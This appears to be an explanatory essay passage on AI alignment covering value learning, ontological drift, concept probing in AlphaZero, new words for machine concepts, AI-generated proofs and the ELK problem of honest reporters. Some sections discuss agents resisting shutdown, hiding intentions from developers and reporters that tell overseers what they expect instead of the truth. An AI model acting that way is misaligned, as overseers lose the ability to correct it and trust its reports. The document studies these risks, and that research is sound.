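An AI's concept of human values is part of its world model, while the AI's own values are whatever its choices steer towards. Suppose an AI predicts what Carol will order in a restaurant, and she chooses fish over meat nine times in ten. If the AI gives fish a probability *p*, its average loss per meal, in bits, is

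$$L=-0.9\log_2 p-0.1\log_2(1-p)$$

With *p* at 0.9, the loss is about 0.47. An AI that has her taste backwards and sets *p* at 0.1 loses about 3.0, so training quickly corrects the mistake. But the formula doesn't include what the AI wants Carol to order. Whether it wants her to eat fish, eat meat, or order the most expensive dish, the loss at 0.9 is still about 0.47, provided that the AI only predicts her order and doesn't influence it.

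People on both sides of the debate accept this distinction. One commenter on Wentworth's post doesn't think Yudkowsky doubts that a smart AI could understand human values, and says the problem is making it care. The commenter who gave the main reply sees little reason to expect that an AI's concept of human values will, by default, affect the AI's own values in a way we'd like. Yudkowsky guesses that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even when the AI has a concept that fits. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He has some hope for techniques such as "retargeting the search", in which developers would find the AI's internal planning process and aim it at a concept they had chosen.

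Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that a model can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. But today's models learn concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early in training, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape their motivations. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't have made our ancestors want reproductive fitness as such, because people had no concept of fitness until recently. This difference is a good reason to discount the analogy with evolution for models trained first on human text, though it only makes a good outcome more likely. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the motivations of current AIs would look quite alien if we really understood them.

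An agent could understand corrigibility without wanting to be corrigible. In item 23 of his list, Yudkowsky reports that researchers at MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent formal description of an agent that accepts being shut down but doesn't try to cause the shutdown. An agent can't achieve most goals after someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist, even if it understands what "let people switch you off" means. Without a formal solution, according to *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, the state of the art involves describing the personality developers want in a natural-language document. For this to work, the model has to understand the description and also apply it to its own conduct.

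### Beliefs that are hard to read and goals that are easy

Whether a concept depends on its user is a separate question from whether it belongs to a belief or a goal, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Refers only to things outside the AI | Depends on the AI's own workings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The room is at 20 degrees | My goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees |
| Goal | Keep the room at 20 degrees | Keep my work easy |

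Goals in the left-hand column can be as readable as any belief. A commenter's example is a robot that tries to minimise the amount of blue in the universe, a goal that concerns the robot itself only if the robot is blue. Many human goals belong in the right-hand column, since people want to be happy, to avoid pain and to have some control over their own futures. But if an AI wanted people to be happy, its goal would refer to people, whom it has learned about by observation. So human values can be reflective for humans without being reflective for an AI that adopts them. Training still may not produce that goal, because how easy a goal is to read doesn't affect premise 4.

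Failed predictions are less likely to correct a system's beliefs about itself than its other beliefs. A heating controller whose world model includes itself might believe "I keep the room at 20" when it actually keeps the thermometer reading at 20. As long as the room temperature and the reading agree, this belief correctly predicts everything the controller does, so no failed prediction corrects it. The controller's belief about its goal is therefore underdetermined in the same way as the goal. The controller could imagine a lamp warming the thermometer and work out what it would do. That would help if its imagined choices came from the same machinery as its real ones, but the controller would then be discovering its goal by running that machinery, and there might be no correct belief to read beforehand.

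Developers also train a language model on how to describe itself, so it can learn to call itself helpful whether or not it is.

This limits how much reading an AI's beliefs can help with honesty. If an AI says that a window is open, researchers can compare the statement with a belief that evidence has had many chances to correct. If it says that it wants to help, they might find a matching belief and correctly conclude that it is sincere, but the belief could still be false.

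## World models that go beyond human concepts

Most of the evidence that networks share human concepts comes from photographs, text and simple games, where people already understand nearly everything there is to predict. This evidence may be a poor guide to an AI that understands the world better than people do. Scientists have often had to change their concepts to make better predictions, and an AI that kept improving would presumably change its own, whether or not people understood the new ones. Ontological drift is the movement of an AI's concepts away from human ones as its abilities grow. If it went far enough, beliefs could become as hard to read as goals in the systems that people most need to understand.

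### Refinement, addition and replacement

How much harm drift does depends on what happens to the old concepts. The mildest kind is refinement, in which the AI draws finer distinctions but our concept survives as a cruder version of its own. Newtonian gravity survived in this way. Newton's theory gives every point in space a gravitational potential Φ, a negative number that is further below zero where gravity is stronger. Einstein's theory describes gravity as curved spacetime instead. But where gravity is weak, a clock's rate compared with that of a clock far from any mass is

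$$1+\frac{\Phi}{c^2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. Someone who knew only Einstein's theory could therefore work out Newton's potential from the behaviour of clocks. At the Earth's surface, Φ/*c*² is about −7 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, and Newton's laws are accurate enough for nearly everything people do there. At the surface of a neutron star it would be about −0.2, and they fail.

The AI also acquires concepts for things that people had no concept of, and it keeps using the old ones. Biologists, for example, added the concept of microbes without giving up "fever" or "wound".

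When a concept is replaced, it has no counterpart in the new model. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. This explained why charcoal leaves so little ash, and why a candle goes out in a closed jar, since the air could absorb only so much phlogiston. But metals get heavier when they burn. Antoine Lavoisier explained this by saying that they take in oxygen, and chemists dropped phlogiston. Even then, some of the old vocabulary could be translated. For example, what Joseph Priestley called "dephlogisticated air" was oxygen.

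The natural latents theorem covers these cases unequally:

| Kind of drift | Can our concept be worked out from the AI's model? | Can the AI's concept be worked out from ours? |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Yes, if ours is a natural latent and both sides make the same predictions about the observations it links | Not guaranteed |
| Addition | Yes, on the same conditions | Not guaranteed |
| Replacement | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

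An AI with a far better theory of air molecules will still predict that two thermometers in a room agree, so the theorem still applies to temperature. It doesn't apply to phlogiston, because the chemistry that replaced it made different predictions about the observations phlogiston was supposed to explain. Strictly, it doesn't apply to Newton's potential either, since Einstein's predictions are slightly different. Physicists can still translate that concept because they have worked out the formula, although the theorem didn't guarantee that one existed.

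A better science probably won't replace most everyday concepts, such as a room, a person or a diamond, because people already predict ordinary objects about as well as anyone could. It is more likely to replace concepts like depression, discussed earlier. People care a great deal about some of the concepts it might discard.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI at the time, had a conjecture about how legibility changes as models improve. Evan Hubinger reported it in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, with the warning that this was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. The curve has four stages:

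1. Very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression, each coefficient has a plain meaning.
2. Somewhat larger models are harder, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and make do with confused ones.
3. Stronger models have clearer concepts. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet.
4. Beyond roughly human level, the concepts remain crisp but become "quite alien".

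The curve fits the three kinds of drift fairly well. Up to human level, a model improves by learning distinctions that people already make, and after that it has to learn ones that people haven't made. But the evidence for the rise comes from a few image classifiers, and the fall was a guess. An AI also doesn't reach human level at everything at once. It can be far better than people at mathematics while still misreading pictures, so different parts of its world model could be at different stages of the curve.

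Hubinger thought the fall in legibility might only reflect the limits of humans reading without help. If other AI systems helped, legibility might keep rising or level off. Legibility would then depend on those systems, and people would need a way to know whether the systems' explanations were faithful.

Chess provides a small test of the curve, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained simple probes to find human chess concepts in its network. They looked for 116 concepts they had programmed themselves and for the components of the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate positions. They repeated the search at every layer and at many points over a million training steps.

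AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but probes found many human concepts in its network, often after about 32,000 training steps. This is good evidence for premise 3, at least within a game whose rules people invented. A few concepts later became harder to recover. As AlphaZero got stronger, the probes predicted Stockfish's measure of threats more accurately at first and then less accurately. Stockfish's measure of material, the total value of the pieces, also became harder to recover from the later layers after about 100,000 steps.

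A falling score could mean that AlphaZero had replaced the human concept, refined it, or begun storing it in a form that a simple probe can't read. One detail favours refinement. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could take Black's queen. The network seems to have been looking a move ahead, which Stockfish's formula doesn't do, so the probe got Stockfish's score wrong because AlphaZero's evaluation was better.

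### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If an AI has concepts that people lack, people may still be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, preferring one and rejecting others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that the network represents it as a direction *v* in its internal activity. They found *v* by solving

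$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> is the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred continuation and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> its activity at the same step of a rejected one. The constraint makes the concept more present in the preferred continuation at every step. Minimising the sum of the sizes of *v*'s entries keeps the concept simple. (If AlphaZero was trying to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)

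Most directions found like this are of little use, because they repeat known ideas or fit only one position. So Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions where the concept applied. They trained this student on examples of the concept and checked whether it then did better on new examples than a student trained on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving under 2% of the original set.

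Each grandmaster then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
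| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. That is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The student networks in the first filter did have such a comparison, so the evidence that these concepts can be taught is stronger for networks than for people.

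In a puzzle on one of the concepts, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could immediately chase it away, then retreated it to a square it could have reached in one move. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle moved the bishop straight to the second square. But the pawn's advance left a weakness near the enemy king, which in one continuation made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained why it worked. The same player found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and in two of four afterwards.

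Chess players already knew all the parts of this idea, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way and gave unusually little weight to rules of thumb such as keeping the queen. Schut and colleagues think that much of AlphaZero's advantage comes from different expectations about which concepts matter in a position. This is closer to refining human concepts or adding to them than to replacing them. Still, the concepts are hard to name briefly. In the later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the nearest label for one of them is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would not help a player choose a move. The grandmasters learned from examples instead.

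The experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the filters selected teachable concepts and the method could find only concepts that the network represents as simple directions. We also can't conclude that people couldn't learn the other 98%, since many of those weren't new or weren't really concepts. And very few people understand any subject as well as these four understand chess.

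### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters can learn an unnamed pattern from puzzles, but puzzles are a slow way to discuss an AI's beliefs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for machine concepts, as they do for new things in their own lives. They argue that larger models won't close the gap between human and machine concepts by themselves. Models came closer to us while they were approaching human ability, but a superhuman machine will widen the gap because it can do things that we don't know how to do. They add that calling a network's feature "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume that it matches the human concept, while a new word reminds them that it may not.

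Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new word's numbers until a prompt such as "Give me a ___ answer" produces the desired kind of answer. In one experiment, the model, Gemma, scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word to mean whatever Gemma scored highly. When asked for an answer that was extremely *not* this, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals. But the effect was small. Gemma gave its "extremely good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

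A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), tested seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap, although nobody had trained the model to describe the words. But a model can evidently use a concept that it describes badly. For a word that made the model use "like" very often, the description closed only 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed all of it.

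In the same experiments, one new word made the model answer in a single sentence. When asked for synonyms of that word, the model listed "lack", which few people would take to mean "short". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. So even when two models share a concept with each other and with us, they may attach it to the wrong English word, and an explanation in fluent English may not mean what it seems to.

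These experiments mostly started from concepts that people had chosen, so they don't show that the method can handle a concept no human has. Even with a new word for a concept, people still have to learn what the concept is. The word only lets them ask for more or less of it, as the grandmasters could have asked for more moves like the one with the bishop.

### Proofs that people can check but not yet read

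Mathematics is now the clearest case of AI producing knowledge faster than people can absorb it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), some of the results came with certificates in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but people had so far understood almost none of them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

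Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, described her first reading of the proof in messages that Aaronson published. She complained, among other things, that the paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and that she could not read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component was for, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered throughout the paper.

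As for the ideas, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" through a recursive construction, which she called "alien craziness". She would have expected one of two other codes, and she still suspected that a proof using a more natural one might exist. But she also wrote that people had a lot to learn "from the aliens".

These were one mathematician's reactions within a day of the release. They show that the proof was hard to read then, but it may become easier. The length of a Lean proof is weak evidence too, since every routine step has to be spelled out. However strange the new code is, the proof has to define it using concepts that mathematicians already have, and mathematicians wrote the conjecture it proves. Drift in mathematics can therefore only add to the shared concepts, whereas nothing forces a neural network to define its internal concepts in terms of ours.

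Moshkovitz's use of Astra is a small example of the AI-assisted reading Hubinger had in mind. If Astra had misled her about the proof, she could have checked its account against the text, and Lean would still have guaranteed the theorem. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking an AI's account of what it believes about a building, a company or a person.

### If translation fails

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes what he would expect if the natural abstraction hypothesis were badly wrong. In his scenario, developers build agents that pursue goals and are much more capable than people. For simplicity, he assumes that no faithful translation of human concepts into the agents' concepts exists at all, perhaps because it would be too long for the agents to hold.

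Developers then can't give an agent human values or make it follow instructions reliably, because it can't represent the values or what the instructions mean. They can't make it corrigible either, unless corrigibility is so natural a concept that even a very alien mind has it. An agent that wanted to keep humans around would be acting on its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted the concept equally well but took fewer resources. Interpretability tools would find only loose correlations that fail in new situations. The agents would also realise that their goals were bound to diverge from ours, which would give them a reason to hide their intentions. Wentworth expects the mismatch to get worse as the agents become more capable. He thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world.

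He calls this version oversimplified. The more realistic possibility is that a translation exists but is very long in the agent's terms, so developers would need great precision to instil it. The scenario is also hard to combine with an agent that predicts people well, because predicting what someone will say about a replacement human requires some representation of how people use the word "human". The agent could have that representation and still never use it in its own thinking about what exists. Predicting what people would say is easily mistaken for translating what the AI believes, and the best-known analysis of that mistake uses the example of a diamond.

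### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that operates a high-tech vault with a diamond inside. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. The diamond stays safe in some of them, but in others a thief takes it and leaves a fake, or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

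To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some form have the information that the camera was tampered with. So the developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those cases right. The *direct translator* converts the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video, and gives the answer a person who saw them would give.

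| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data contain the first two rows but not the third, because people would mislabel it. If such a case is included anyway, the wrong label favours the human simulator, which copies people's mistakes.

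More cameras or cleverer labelling might help, but Christiano and colleagues look for methods that would work in the worst case, and they find a counterexample to each of their proposals. In one proposal, a person secretly operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then supplies the correct labels. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would fail to match those labels. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would still match them, but it would miss any trick that depended on physics people don't know.

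Developers could use AI assistants to teach people that physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary training may acquire knowledge much more efficiently than any process people can follow. Training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why. People's understanding would then always lag behind the AI's. They could instead adopt whatever model predicts best, but that model might have no variable for a diamond, and it would be unclear how to use it to answer the question.

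### Why drift favours the wrong reporter

Direct translation gets harder as the predictor's concepts move away from ours. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in the room, the direct translator only has to search those positions for a diamond. If the predictor tracks atoms, the translator also needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. If the predictor uses quantum fields, that rule is longer still. The human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from a video, and the length of that model doesn't depend on the predictor.

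Suppose that the translator takes *T* bits to describe and the simulator takes *S* bits, and that each extra bit halves a reporter's chance of being learned, as in the earlier calculations. If training must end with one of the two, the chance that it ends with the honest one is

$$\frac{1}{1+2^{\,T-S}}$$

The probability of getting an honest reporter is 99.9% when the translator is ten bits shorter and 0.1% when it is ten bits longer. Drift increases *T* but doesn't change *S*, so a method that reliably produced honest reporters could start to fail quite suddenly as the predictor improved, with no change in the answers anyone could check. Real training is much messier, but the direction of the effect seems right.

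Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties on things other than length. For example, developers could reward reporters for needing less of the predictor's computation. A reporter that reads the predictor's early conclusions can answer "No" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, whereas the human simulator seems to have to wait until it is clear whether anyone will notice. The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that it will be stolen, so a reporter rewarded for using less computation can already answer "Yes".

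They thought penalizing the reporter's computation time was more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they left the question open.

The report doesn't estimate how likely severe drift is. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI would think directly in terms of atoms or strings, and worry most about "messy" mismatches that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions of any kind. They are unsure whether mismatched concepts make up 50% of the remaining difficulty or only 5%.

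### When the concepts are shared

The diamond problem remains even if there is no drift. Suppose the predictor has exactly our concepts, including one variable for "the diamond is in the vault" and another for "people will believe the diamond is in the vault". A reporter that reads the first variable is about as simple as one that reads the second, and the two reporters give the same answer whenever people are right. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 training videos because the picture misled them, the honest reporter, which reads the first variable, gets 100 answers marked wrong and the other gets none.

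In the formula above, *S* also becomes small, because an AI that predicts people already contains most of the human simulator. Natural abstractions therefore make both reporters easier to learn, but don't determine which one training will produce. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about honest answers, described earlier, leads to the same conclusion without assuming that the AI's concepts differ from ours.

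If the AI shares our concepts, though, researchers can look for both variables inside the predictor without training a reporter. They could then change only one of them and see whether the predictions change as they should. If they make the AI represent the diamond as still being there, and it then predicts that the thief will come back for it, they have probably found the right variable. If the AI's concepts were badly mismatched with ours, researchers wouldn't know what to look for.

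The Alignment Research Center has since studied a less demanding approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* also addresses how to distinguish a diamond that is safe from one that only appears to be, but it aims to detect when something unusual is behind the prediction. This might work without a full translation. People would learn that a video shows a diamond for a different reason from usual, but they would still have to find out whether the reason was a thief or a new light bulb.

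### Whether drift reverses the comparison

If an agent's goal is built from the concepts in its world model, both become harder to read as those concepts drift away from human ones. The effect on the goal may be larger, since a single untranslatable concept can make the description of a goal that combines several concepts unreliable.

An AI's goal can still be easier to read than its beliefs when the goal uses only concepts that haven't drifted. AlphaZero's search, for example, is built to win, and anyone who knows the rules of chess understands what winning is. It took four grandmasters and a good deal of mathematics to uncover its ideas about how to win. But premise 4 hardly applies to AlphaZero, since its designers wrote the rules of chess into its training and built its search around the result of the game. When training has to produce the goal, nobody can read it off the rules. Even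 AlphaZero puzzled people by choosing slow wins over quick ones. Nothing in its training penalised a long game, so it had no reason to win quickly.

Drift also raises a difficulty for goals that has no parallel for beliefs. Suppose a heating controller wants the room to be warm, and later discovers that warmth has two parts, the temperature of the air, *A*, and the heat radiating from the walls, *R*. Throughout its training the two were equal. Its old goal could now become any mixture

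$$wA+(1-w)R,\qquad 0\le w\le 1$$

because every value of *w* agrees with everything the controller has ever been rewarded for. Better predictions forced it to separate *A* from *R*, and further observations will correct its beliefs about each of them. Observations won't tell it what *w* should be, unless its goal was to provide whatever people find comfortable. This is only refinement, the mildest kind of drift. After replacement, the agent would have to find a successor for a concept that no longer refers to anything. A chemist who had wanted to conserve phlogiston could have switched to conserving fuel, or to keeping oxygen away from it, or could have dropped the project.

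So when an AI's concepts drift, its beliefs may stay accurate but become hard to read. Its goal also becomes hard to read, and is no longer fully determined. People who had translated the goal correctly before the change would have to translate it again.

For safety, being able to read a few important beliefs matters more than being able to read an AI's average belief. Whether the diamond is in the vault is a question about ordinary objects, so even an AI with many alien concepts could have a readable answer to it. Its beliefs about why a plan will keep the diamond there are more likely to be unreadable. The developers might then be unable to tell whether a step in the plan was a mistake, a trick or a very good move, like the grandmaster looking at the bishop on a strange square before the solution was explained.
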